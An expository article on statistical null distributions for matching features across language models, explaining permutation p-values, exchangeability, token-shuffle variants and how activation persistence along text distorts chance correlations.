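# Shuffling, input permutation and circular shifts as null tests for matching features across language models

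## Comparing features across language models, and what a null distribution is for

Feature matching is the search for internal units in two separately trained language models that respond to the same text in the same way. It is part of interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Much of its appeal is that if units recur across models, a researcher who has explained a unit once need not start again with every new model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) add in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that detailed manual work on one model makes much less sense if every model differs completely in its details. The usual evidence that two units match is a correlation between their responses. With tens of thousands of candidates in each model, some pairs will correlate by chance, so a claimed match needs an estimate of how large chance correlations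 can get.

### Two matrices from one text

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's layers then compute long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Many matching studies use activations from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, where each number is the output of one neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

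Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which an encoder scores every direction at each token, keeps the 128 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions, each weighted by its score, to approximate the original activations. A direction's activation at a token is its score after the cutoff, which is zero for most directions at most tokens. Below, "feature" means either a neuron or an SAE direction.

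To compare two models, A and B, we run both on the same text of T tokens and record the value of every feature at every token. This gives one matrix per model, with T rows and one column per feature. Row t corresponds to the same position in the text in both matrices. Each column is one feature's activation sequence, which is the list of its values at successive tokens.

The rows don't line up automatically when the models use different tokenizers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) matches neurons in models of up to 30 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. It keeps only the boundaries that both tokenizers place at the same byte of the text, and averages each neuron's activations over the tokens that overlap each resulting span. Ognev and colleagues instead extend a window in each model's token stream until all the windows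 decode to the same text, and read the activation at the last token of each. Both methods align the rows, and a shuffle or a shift later deliberately breaks that alignment.

The match score between feature i of model A and feature j of model B is usually the Pearson correlation of their two columns:

r(i, j) = (1/T) × the sum over t of [(a(t) − mean of a) / sd of a] × [(b(t) − mean of b) / sd of b]

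Here a(t) and b(t) are the two activations at token t, and sd is the standard deviation. The score is 1 if the two sequences rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the score is unaffected if one model's activations are ten times larger than the other's.

A researcher rarely knows in advance which feature of B to compare with feature i, so the usual procedure computes r(i, j) for every j and takes the feature with the largest value as the best match. For two copies of GPT2-medium, with 98,304 neurons each, this requires nearly ten billion correlations. Dravid and colleagues are stricter and accept a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. Even so, the largest of 98,304 correlations would normally be above zero by chance, even if nothing in model B were related to neuron i.

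### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied this procedure to five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random starting weights, which is about the most favourable case for finding matches. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found the best match for each neuron of the first model in each of the other four. They averaged the four match scores, subtracted a baseline, and called the result the excess correlation. Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (1.27 percent) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small.

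Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using the same threshold but a twentieth of the text (5 million tokens). On average, 4.74 percent of neurons passed after 100,000 training steps, 5.56 percent after 200,000 and 5.71 percent after 300,000. The baseline in both studies is the best correlation with the other model's neurons after a random rotation within each layer. The rotation keeps the inputs aligned, so this baseline tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do. It does not test whether they match better than unrelated features would.

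The threshold is a convention. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled cut-off exists, and the follow-up shows that the results depend heavily on the choice. At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the share of universal neurons to 11.33 percent, and raising it to 0.6 reduces the share to 2.41 percent. Correlations between SAE features are similarly hard to interpret. Ognev and colleagues trained one shared set of SAE features on four models of about a billion parameters, and report that these features correlate across the models 1.8 times as strongly as features from separate SAEs that were paired afterwards by best correlation. That ratio ranks the two methods but doesn't show whether either exceeds chance. Judging the separate SAEs' score requires knowing what unrelated features would have scored on the same text after the same search.

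### The null distribution and the permutation p-value

Researchers compare an observed match score with a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores when the null hypothesis is true and the relation being tested is absent. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a score at least as large as the observed one. Textbook formulas for the null distribution of a correlation assume independent samples, but samples from running text are not independent, so researchers usually build the distribution from the data. They reorder the rows of one model's matrix to break the link between the two models, recompute the score, and repeat this many times to collect null scores. If the observed score was a best match, each repetition must also search all of B's features.

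Suppose, for example, that five unrelated texts have each yielded one number from model A and one from model B. In the order of the texts, A's numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and B's are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The correlation is 0.8. If the two models' numbers are unrelated, all 120 possible orders of B's numbers were equally likely. Eight of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more: the observed order, the perfectly sorted one and six others. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or about 0.067. A correlation of 0.8 would look strong in a table of matched neurons, but here it is not significant at the customary 5 percent level.

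Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011) give the general form of this example in *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, a work on recordings from nerve cells. If the pairs are drawn independently from one distribution, and the two members of each pair are unrelated, then every ordering of the first members is equally likely, whatever the order of the second members.

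With millions of rows nobody can list every order. The researcher draws K reorderings at random, counts the null scores that are at least as large as the observed one, and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (K + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement, which under the null hypothesis is one more draw from the same pool. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this p-value is valid, meaning that if the null hypothesis of exchangeability (defined below) is true, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 0.05, and likewise for any other level. Without the 1, p could be exactly zero.

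This difference matters once a study runs thousands of tests. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give a genetics example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 reorderings for each. If no gene has any effect, the uncorrected formula still yields about 30 p-values of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, since zero is below every threshold. By the same arithmetic, the 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium would yield about 98 such false matches. With the correct formula, p can never fall below 1/(K + 1). A researcher who tests every neuron separately and divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) therefore needs nearly two million reorderings before even a perfect match can pass.

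### When reordering is legitimate

This argument depends on treating every order as equally likely, which requires exchangeability. Random variables Z1, …, Zn are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two variables, each 0 or 1, that come out as (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each and as (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each. The variables are dependent, since they tend to differ, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so they are still exchangeable.

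A permutation test of whether two sequences are independent is valid if the sequence being reordered is exchangeable, whatever structure the other sequence has.

An experimenter can sometimes guarantee the property by randomizing. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) traces the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose colleague claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to split eight cups into two groups of four, so a colleague who was only guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70. Because Fisher had randomized the order himself, he needed no further assumption about the cups. The tokens of a text do not come in a randomized order, so a researcher who shuffles them has to assume that their order made no difference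 to begin with.

Shuffling tokens usually destroys real structure, because activations in language models persist measurably from token to token. A feature that responds to quoted speech, for example, may switch on at the opening quotation mark and stay on until the closing one. Scattering those active tokens over a whole corpus produces an arrangement that the model would hardly ever produce. Amarasingham and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own field, where experimenters shuffle repeated trials to test whether two cells are independent. The procedure also tests whether the trials are independent and identically distributed, so a low p-value can reflect a violation of that condition even when the cells are unrelated. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) makes the more general point that, without exchangeability, a permutation test is invalid unless the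 parameters of the process happen to satisfy strict conditions. Such a test can reject a true null hypothesis more often than its stated rate.

A smaller problem remains even when the pairs are independent draws. Reordering one side gives an exact test of independence, which is a stronger hypothesis than zero correlation. As Ritzwoller and colleagues explain, two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, for instance if they tend to be far from their means at the same time. The correlation then varies more across samples than across reorderings, and in extreme cases the test rejects nearly every time although the true correlation is zero. Dividing the correlation by an estimate of its spread corrects this in large samples. Without that step, a rejection shows that the two features depend on each other somehow, but doesn't establish a linear relation.

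Autocorrelation is the correlation of a sequence with itself a given number of steps earlier, called the lag. A feature that stays on for twenty tokens at a time has high autocorrelation at lag 1 and less at lag 15. An exchangeable sequence would have the same correlation at every lag, so a sequence whose autocorrelation fades as the lag grows is not exchangeable.

A sequence is stationary if its statistics do not depend on position, so that, for example, every stretch of ten tokens has the same joint distribution. A stationary sequence can still be strongly autocorrelated. A feature that fires mainly at the start of each document is not stationary within the document, because its average activation changes with position.

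Stationarity is weaker than exchangeability, but a weaker property can be enough if the researcher uses fewer reorderings. According to Ritzwoller and colleagues, a test needs a set of transformations that leave the distribution of the data unchanged whenever the null hypothesis is true. The set must be a group, meaning that undoing one transformation or combining two gives another in the set. All permutations of the tokens form one such set. All permutations of whole documents form another, far smaller set that preserves the order within each document. Which units may a researcher reorder in two matrices of activations from the same text, and what hypothesis does each reordering test?

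## Shuffling tokens: what it keeps and what it destroys

The token shuffle reorders individual tokens. The researcher does this after both models have processed the text and their activation matrices have been stored, so neither model runs again.

The researcher randomly permutes the rows of B's matrix and leaves A's unchanged, so that A's activations on one token are paired with B's activations on another. The rest works like any other permutation test.

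Reordering both matrices would gain nothing, since the scores depend only on which rows meet.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this procedure to test whether vision and language models represent the same inputs similarly. Each of their 1,024 rows is a separate image with its text, and they average the language model's activations over all the tokens of that text. These rows are plausibly exchangeable, unlike successive tokens. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted permutations that preserve their dependence.

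### What one permutation changes

*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a work on brain responses to natural stimuli, argues that the properties a permutation method holds fixed define the null hypothesis it tests. On this view, whether random shuffling is appropriate depends on what it holds fixed.

The shuffle reorders the numbers in each column of B's matrix without changing their values. A feature that fired on 300 tokens still fires on 300 tokens, with the same strengths, so its mean, standard deviation and firing rate (the share of tokens on which it is active) stay the same. In the formula for the Pearson correlation, only the products of A's and B's activations change.

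Applying the same permutation to all of model B's features moves each token's row of activations intact. Two features that fired together on a token still fire together afterward, so the shuffle preserves all correlations among B's features.

Shuffling tokens destroys the alignment between the two models, as intended. It also destroys the order of the tokens, so a run of twenty active tokens becomes twenty isolated ones. It breaks up documents, so rows from a recipe end up among rows from a contract. It also removes any dependence on position, so a feature that fired only on the first token of each document may now fire anywhere. For models of brain recordings, *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the free shuffle because losing the time correlation makes chance similarity look smaller than it is.

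### The null distribution for Pearson correlation

The mean and variance of the shuffled scores follow from a short calculation. Let n be the number of tokens, and let x(t) and y(t) be the activations of one feature from each model, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. After a permutation π the match score is

r = (1/n) × the sum over t of x(t) y(π(t))

For any t, y(π(t)) is equally likely to be any of the n values of y. Those values average zero, so the mean of r over all permutations is exactly zero.

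The variance is then the average of r², which is 1/n² times a sum over all pairs of tokens s and t. Each term is x(s) x(t) times the average of y(π(s)) y(π(t)).

- Where s and t are the same token, the average of y² is 1 and the x(t)² add up to n. These terms contribute n.
- Where s and t differ, the average is slightly negative. The values of y sum to zero, so the square of their sum is zero as well. That square consists of the n squared values, which add up to n, and the n(n − 1) products of different values, which must therefore add up to −n. Their average is −1/(n − 1). The products of different x values also add up to −n, so these terms contribute n/(n − 1).

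Adding the two contributions gives

variance of r = (1/n²) × [n + n/(n − 1)] = 1/(n − 1)

For the five unrelated texts in the earlier example, the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the observed correlation of 0.8 was only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. For the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 0.0001. If the null scores are roughly normal, the largest of 98,304 would be about 0.0004. Against this null, a correlation of 0.001 is highly significant, and a threshold of 0.5 is far higher than necessary.

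The formula is exact for any data, normally distributed or not. It doesn't depend on the original order of the tokens, so it is the same for a feature that activates on random tokens as for one that stays active for whole paragraphs.

The variance doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. Jaffrey and Dushkoff (2020), in *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations*, give a method for deriving the higher moments, which depend on the central moments of the data. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the shuffled correlation, multiplied by √n, approaches a standard normal distribution as the sample grows. For features that fire rarely, though, even a sample with many tokens may contain too few activations for this large-sample result to apply.

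### Counting shared tokens for sparse features

Suppose we record only whether each feature is active. A's feature fires on a of the n tokens and B's feature on b. The shuffle deals B's b active rows out at random over n places, a of which are places where A's feature is active. The number of shared active tokens then follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes draws without replacement:

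P(k shared) = C(a, k) × C(n − a, b − k) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of n. The mean is λ = ab/n. When both features are rare, the distribution is close to a Poisson distribution with the same mean, for which P(k shared) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

The same reasoning works with features in place of tokens. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives k²/d as the average number of active features shared by two unrelated selections of k features out of d.

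If A's feature is active on 200 of 100,000 tokens and B's on 300, shuffling leaves them with an average overlap of 200 × 300 / 100,000 = 0.6 tokens. About 55 percent of shuffles give no shared token, 33 percent give one, 10 percent give two, and 2 percent give three or more.

Now suppose that the real data show five shared tokens. The Pearson correlation of the two on-off sequences is then 0.018, which few people would notice in a table of match scores, but it is 5.7 standard deviations above zero. The chance of such a score is about 6 in a billion under a normal distribution and about 4 in 10,000 under the hypergeometric distribution. The normal approximation is wrong by a factor of tens of thousands because a count with a mean of 0.6 is strongly skewed. Researchers who shuffle should therefore use the null scores themselves, or the exact distribution of the count, rather than a z-score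 computed from the null scores' standard deviation.

Five shared tokens are good evidence for a pair chosen in advance, but they are no evidence for a pair found by searching model B for the best match to A's feature. If model B had 16,384 features, each firing on 300 tokens, about six of them would share five or more tokens with A's feature by chance.

### Within documents, and feature by feature

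A researcher can restrict the permutation so that rows move only within their own document. Each feature then keeps its average activation in every document, and the null distribution is no longer centred on zero. Its mean is the part of the correlation that comes from the document averages:

mean of r = the sum over documents of (share of tokens) × (A's document mean − A's overall mean) × (B's document mean − B's overall mean) / (sd of a × sd of b)

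A hypothetical corpus has 100 documents, ten of them in French, and each document has 1,000 tokens. Two features, one from each model, fire on half the tokens of every French document and nowhere else, but each model's half is chosen independently. Their correlation is about 0.47. Shuffling tokens across the whole corpus gives a null centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the match looks overwhelming. The match is unremarkable when tokens are shuffled only within documents, because that null is centred on 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.005.

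The right null depends on the claim. If the claim is that both features respond to French, comparing them with the within-document null removes the agreement that supports it. The whole-corpus null is too easy to beat when the claim is that they respond to the same words. Neither shuffle preserves token order, so even the within-document shuffle breaks up runs of active tokens.

Another variant draws a separate permutation for each feature of B. For a single pair chosen in advance, the variance is still 1/(n − 1), but results that involve several features change because separate permutations destroy co-firing. For example, if a sparse autoencoder keeps exactly 128 active features per token, separate shuffles would leave some tokens with 115 and others with 140, which the autoencoder could never produce.

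The algebra used for the variance also gives the effect on a best-match search. Under a shared permutation, the null scores of A's feature with two features of B correlate exactly as strongly as those two features correlate with each other. (*Moment based gene set tests* uses covariances of this kind for groups of genes.) Under separate permutations, the null scores are uncorrelated. So if B contains fifty near-copies of one feature, they have roughly one chance of a high null score between them under a shared permutation, but fifty under separate permutations. Separate permutations therefore tend to make the largest null score too high, which makes the test for a best match conservative in this respect.

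*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) applies both kinds of permutation to language models' judgements of whether they can answer test questions. One null shuffles each model's column of judgements separately. The other shuffles each model's confidence and actual performance together, which keeps the relation between them and randomizes only which questions are compared across models.

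Gröger and colleagues apply one permutation to all layers of model B, then recompute the maximum score over all pairs of layers. In their simulations with unrelated models, correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced inflated scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure. The equivalent for feature matching is to apply one permutation to all of B's features and then repeat the full search.

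### Other operations called shuffling

Some studies shuffle words before the model reads them. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, permute the words within each sentence to test whether the units associated with a language depend on word order. The model computes new activations for the scrambled text, so even a single feature's distribution of values can change. If two models read the same scrambled text, their activations are still aligned, so shuffling the words gives no null distribution for a match between them.

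Permuting feature labels is a different operation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) tests whether a language model still predicts text well when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations at one layer. The paper applies the same random relabelling of all the SAE's features to every input. Each coefficient then multiplies the direction of some other feature, while the number of active coefficients and their values stay the same. The gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with the reconstruction rises substantially in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. This shows that reconstruction depends on which feature carries which value, but the test involves only one model at a time. In a best-match search across two models, relabelling the columns of B's activation matrix would leave the set of candidate correlations unchanged.

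Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose to match SAE features between models trained on different languages, with translated sentences as rows and features as columns. One of their planned baselines permutes the rows, which breaks the correspondence between sentences. Another shuffles the columns before the matching step. But their matching algorithm finds the best one-to-one assignment whatever order the columns are in, so it would recover the original pairs and the original score. Shuffling the columns gives a baseline only if the researcher keeps the random pairing and skips the matching.

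Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, keep the random pairing. They first pair each SAE feature of one model with the feature of the other whose activations correlate with it most, on 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for the Gemma models. They then compare only the decoder weights, the vectors that give each feature its direction, using two measures. SVCCA finds the combinations of weights that correlate best across the paired features. RSA tests whether features that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other.

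Their baseline randomly re-pairs the features' decoder vectors between the two models. It leaves the tokens in place and does not recompute the activation correlations. For one pair of layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the matched features score 0.70 on SVCCA, while random pairings average 0.009. They also re-pair features within topic groups. In two Pythia models, 24 emotion features score 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. In two Gemma models, 21 country features score 0.39 against 0.17, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.07).

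These comparisons are good evidence that pairing features by activation also lines up the weights. The random pairings involve no text, so autocorrelation in the text cannot distort them. However, the comparisons apply to a whole set of pairs, so they do not show that any one activation correlation in the set is larger than chance.

Unlike these operations, the token shuffle breaks the token-by-token alignment between two models' activations. Its variants differ in what else they break.

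| Property | Whole corpus, one permutation | Within documents, one permutation | Whole corpus, separate for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature's values and firing rate | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Co-firing within the model | Kept | Kept | Destroyed |
| Document averages | Destroyed | Kept | Destroyed |
| Order of tokens | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Dependence on position in the document | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
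| Alignment between the models | Destroyed | Destroyed for tokens, kept for documents | Destroyed |
| Mean of the null score for one pair | 0 | The correlation due to document averages | 0 |

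## How strongly language model activations persist along a text

Token shuffling requires exchangeable tokens, and activations on real text violate that condition in three ways. Activations on nearby tokens are similar. Activations on tokens from the same document are similar even far apart, for instance because the tokens share a language or a subject. Some activations also depend on the position in the text. One feature can show all three kinds of dependence, but they have different causes, and researchers can partly measure them separately.

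### Words come in bursts

Some of the dependence is in the text before any model reads it. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured the gaps between successive uses of a word in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism, with about 200 million words in all. The words "theory" and "also" are equally common there, and each turns up about once in 820 words. In a randomly ordered text the gaps would follow an exponential distribution. The real gaps fit a stretched exponential:

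P(gap > τ) = exp(−a τ^β)

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and a is set to give the correct average gap. A β of 1 corresponds to random order, and a smaller β means stronger clustering. The fitted β is 0.85 for "also" and 0.46 for "theory". In random order, 9.5 percent of the gaps would be shorter than 82 words, a tenth of the average. With the fitted values, the share is 14 percent for "also" and 40 percent for "theory". Words that mark the topic, such as "design" and "selection", cluster most. So a feature that fired only on the word "theory" would fire in bursts, even if the model used no context.

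Even units with no topic of their own, such as letters, can have long-range correlations. *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti, 2012) turned ten novels into sequences of zeros and ones, for example by marking every "prince" in *War and Peace*, and looked for correlations at distances of up to 1 percent of the book. Shuffling the zeros and ones, which amounts to a token shuffle, destroyed all correlation. Shuffling only the gaps between occurrences left the correlation of "prince" largely intact, so it comes from the very uneven sizes of the gaps. The same gap shuffle removed the long-range correlations of the letter "e". Altmann and colleagues suggest that topics make certain words cluster, which causes the letters in those words to be correlated too.

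### Layer autocorrelation and firing episodes

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured persistence inside five language models: Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used two English corpora, WikiText and the Pile. For each layer they define an autocorrelation at lag τ:

c(τ) = average of φ(T − τ) · φ(T)

φ(T) is the layer's whole activation vector at the last token of a text sample, φ(T − τ) is the vector τ tokens earlier, and the dot stands for the dot product. The average runs over 500 samples of equal length. Before taking it, they subtract the mean activation at each position and rescale the vectors so that c(0) is 1. Subtracting the mean removes whatever all samples have in common at a given position, such as an unusual first token.

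In all five models, c(τ) tends to grow with depth at any lag, though the curves for Pythia-160M cross in places. It decays within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest layers it reaches a plateau that extends across the whole sample.

This autocorrelation combines all the features of a layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo track individual SAE features using firing episodes, which are unbroken runs of tokens on which a feature is active. The persistence of an episode from token s to token e is its length, e − s + 1. They average the persistence over all of a feature's episodes, then take the mean or median over the 1,000 features of the layer that are active on the most tokens.

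Persistence also grows with depth in every model. Most of the growth comes in the first half of the network, and in the last quarter persistence flattens or declines slightly. In Gemma 2 2B on the Pile, mean persistence rises from 1.1 to 1.8 tokens. Individual features vary widely. At the first layer, almost every feature fires for one token at a time. In deeper layers, some features have episodes that average tens of tokens, but fewer than 1 percent of the features in any layer average more than 25.

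The mean of 1.8 tokens understates the dependence because it counts every episode equally. If a feature has nine episodes of one token and one of twenty, its mean persistence is 2.9, but 20 of its 29 active tokens belong to a single episode. The strict definition also ends an episode at the first inactive token, even if the feature is active again at the next one. Bridging these one-token gaps raises a layer's mean persistence by 10 to 44 percent. The persistence of rarer features is unknown because they have too few episodes for a stable average.

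Persistence and the sum of c(τ) over all lags agree fairly well, with a correlation across a model's layers of between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model, the corpus and whether the mean or median is used. Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed one persistent feature's direction from the activations during its longest episodes, which reduced the autocorrelation there by 3 to 13 percent. As a control, they instead removed a feature that was active at the start of the episode but did not persist, which reduced the autocorrelation by at most 0.7 percent. Some of this difference may reflect the features' size. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, the persistent features accounted for about four times as much of the activations' squared length as the control features did.

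### Separating token order from document averages

A feature can have long episodes of activity by chance, even when the order of the tokens has no structure. If it is active on a fraction f of the tokens, independently at each one, its episodes have a mean length of 1/(1 − f) tokens, so a feature active on half the tokens would have episodes averaging two tokens.

Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore shuffled the token positions within each sample, for Gemma 2 2B on the Pile. This is the within-document shuffle described earlier, applied to a single model. For comparison, they also shuffled tokens across the whole corpus.

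| Order of the tokens | Mean persistence from shallow to deep layers | What can contribute to it |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Rises from 1.1 to 1.8 tokens | Overall frequency, differences between samples, token order |
| Shuffled within each sample | Stays between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens | Overall frequency, differences between samples |
| Shuffled across the corpus | Same as for independent firing, no growth with depth | Overall frequency |

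The features in this test are active on 3 to 7 percent of tokens on average, so runs of active tokens would average about 1.05 tokens by chance. The within-sample shuffle gives slightly longer runs because features are concentrated in certain texts. A feature that is active on 5 percent of tokens in the corpus may be active on 25 percent of tokens in one sample, where chance produces runs averaging 1.33 tokens. Where the real mean run length reaches 1.8 tokens, differences between samples can explain at most about a third of the excess over independent firing, and the rest comes from the order of the tokens.

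The autocorrelation at long lags has a different source. After the within-sample shuffle, c(τ) no longer decays. It takes the same value at every lag, and that value grows with depth. To see why, let m be the mean activation vector of a sample of T tokens, and let δ(t) = φ(t) − m be the deviation at token t. Over all permutations, the average dot product between two different positions is

|m|² − (1/(T − 1)) × (average of |δ(t)|²)

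The second term is the same small negative correction as in the variance of the shuffled match score. Its magnitude here is less than 0.01, which leaves |m|², the squared distance between the sample's average activation and the average over all samples.

A shuffle within samples cannot change m, and it makes every order of the deviations equally likely. It therefore removes what comes from order and leaves what comes from averages. Cagnetta and Acevedo confirmed this by subtracting m from the activations in their real order, which removed the plateau at long lags and left the decaying part at shorter lags. The sum of that decaying part over lags grows through the first half of the network and then levels off, much as persistence does.

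The samples used to measure persistence were at most 225 tokens long, so a "sample average" is not quite a document average. If an article discusses one subject for 300 tokens and then moves on, the subject looks constant within a sample even though it changes within the document.

### How long individual features last

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, followed features over longer distances, in Pile documents of up to 1,024 tokens. They trained two standard types of SAE on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma 2 2B. For feature j, they take the projection p_j(t) of the model's activation vector at token t onto the feature's decoder direction. The persistence at lag τ is

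R_j(τ) = [mean of p_j(t + τ) when j is active at t − overall mean of p_j] / [mean of p_j(t) when j is active at t − overall mean of p_j]

Suppose the projection averages 2 over all tokens, 10 on tokens where the feature is active, and 4 at positions sixteen tokens later. Then R_j(16) = (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. A value of 1 means the projection is still as high as it was on the active tokens, and 0 means it has returned to its average over all tokens.

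R_j(τ) differs from the autocorrelation of the feature's activation sequence. The projection can stay above average after the SAE's cutoff has set the activation to zero, so the signal may last longer than the firing episode. For a match score computed from SAE activations, firing episodes are the more direct measure of persistence.

As a control, Luo and colleagues had the model read text made of sentences from different documents, with no two neighbouring sentences from the same document. This keeps the word order within each sentence and removes only the continuity between sentences.

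Median persistence in real documents is still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag tested, whereas in the control text it falls to about zero well before then. The fitted power law, τ^(−β), where τ is the lag, has an exponent β of about 0.32 for real documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. On the fitted curves, doubling the lag reduces persistence by about 20 percent in real documents and by almost half in the control, so at lag 512 it is about 14 percent of its lag-1 value in real documents and less than half a percent in the control. Long-range persistence therefore depends on what the sentences of a document have in common.

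These are medians, and features vary widely. Luo and colleagues fitted a weight for each feature that shows whether its activation at one token helps to reconstruct the model's activation at the next. The weight was positive, meaning that the earlier activation helped, for 76 to 91 percent of features, depending on the model and type of SAE. Using the earlier activations reduced the reconstruction error by less than 1 percent. With activations from the control text, the average weight was close to zero.

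They then built an SAE that learns a separate persistence for every feature. Each feature has a state h_j(t), which mixes its previous state with its new activation a_j(t):

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

A feature's state follows the current token when λ_j is near 0 and changes slowly when λ_j is near 1. Training gave most features a small λ_j and a few a large one. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for cosmology has a λ_j of 0.918, so about half of its state remains after eight tokens. A feature for the phrase "all of" has a λ_j of 0.000013, so almost none of its state carries over to the next token. Features with a larger λ_j also have a higher median R_j(τ), so the coefficients agree with the direct measurement. How much a match score varies by chance depends on how persistent both features are, so a single correction for the whole dictionary would be wrong for many pairs.

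### Shared context and document boundaries

The similarity between tokens of one document is easiest to see in whole activation vectors. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected the activation at a token onto the space spanned by the earlier activations in the same text. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80 percent of the variance. Some of that would be explained by any 500 vectors. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent of the variance of a random vector spread evenly over them. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so 500 tokens of unrelated text would probably capture more.

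The result is evidence of strong dependence between tokens, but not specifically of dependence on their order. Tokens that share a subject can be predicted from one another in any order, so they could still be exchangeable within their document, though not across the corpus.

If much of the dependence comes from the document, features should switch when the document changes. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* by running Gemma 2 2B on a single text that joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The eight most active features of their SAE mostly switched on and off at the boundaries and were fairly steady in between. But some kept firing in later passages on unrelated subjects, which Bhalla and colleagues take as a sign that the model retains earlier context.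 So if a researcher packs several documents into one input, the activations on one document can depend on the document before it.

The clean switching is partly due to an additional training objective, which makes a fifth of this SAE's features respond similarly to adjacent tokens. On another spliced text, the most active features of a standard SAE fired across all three passages and fluctuated from token to token. These two examples illustrate the behavior but don't show how many features stay active across a boundary, or for how long.

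### Position in the text

Lubana and colleagues also tested whether the dependence is the same throughout a text. They computed the cosine similarity between the activations at evenly spaced tokens and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In both models, the similarity at a given lag changed with position, so the activation sequences are not stationary. This matters for circular shifts as well as shuffles.

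A second measurement supports the same conclusion. The number of directions the activations occupy, estimated from the similarities between activations at the same position in different texts, rises steadily along the text, as if the model were accumulating information. When the tokens within each text are randomly permuted, the number is nearly constant, because every position then holds a mixture of early and late tokens.

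*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some neurons activate only at the first few positions, whatever the text. It identifies position-dependent neurons more generally by computing the mutual information between position and whether a neuron is active, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Cagnetta and Acevedo note that a few tokens, including the first token of every sample, have activation vectors ten to a hundred times as long as those of other tokens. An extreme value that recurs at the same place can produce a high match score on its own. Suppose two features are unrelated on ordinary tokens, where each has mean 0 and variance 1, but both have the value 50 on the first token of every 1,000-token document. The first tokens add 50²/1,000 = 2.5 to the covariance and to each variance, so the correlation is about 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. A token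 shuffle scatters the extreme values, which makes this match look far above chance. Leaving out the first token would remove the problem in this example, but not the slower changes that Lubana and colleagues found.

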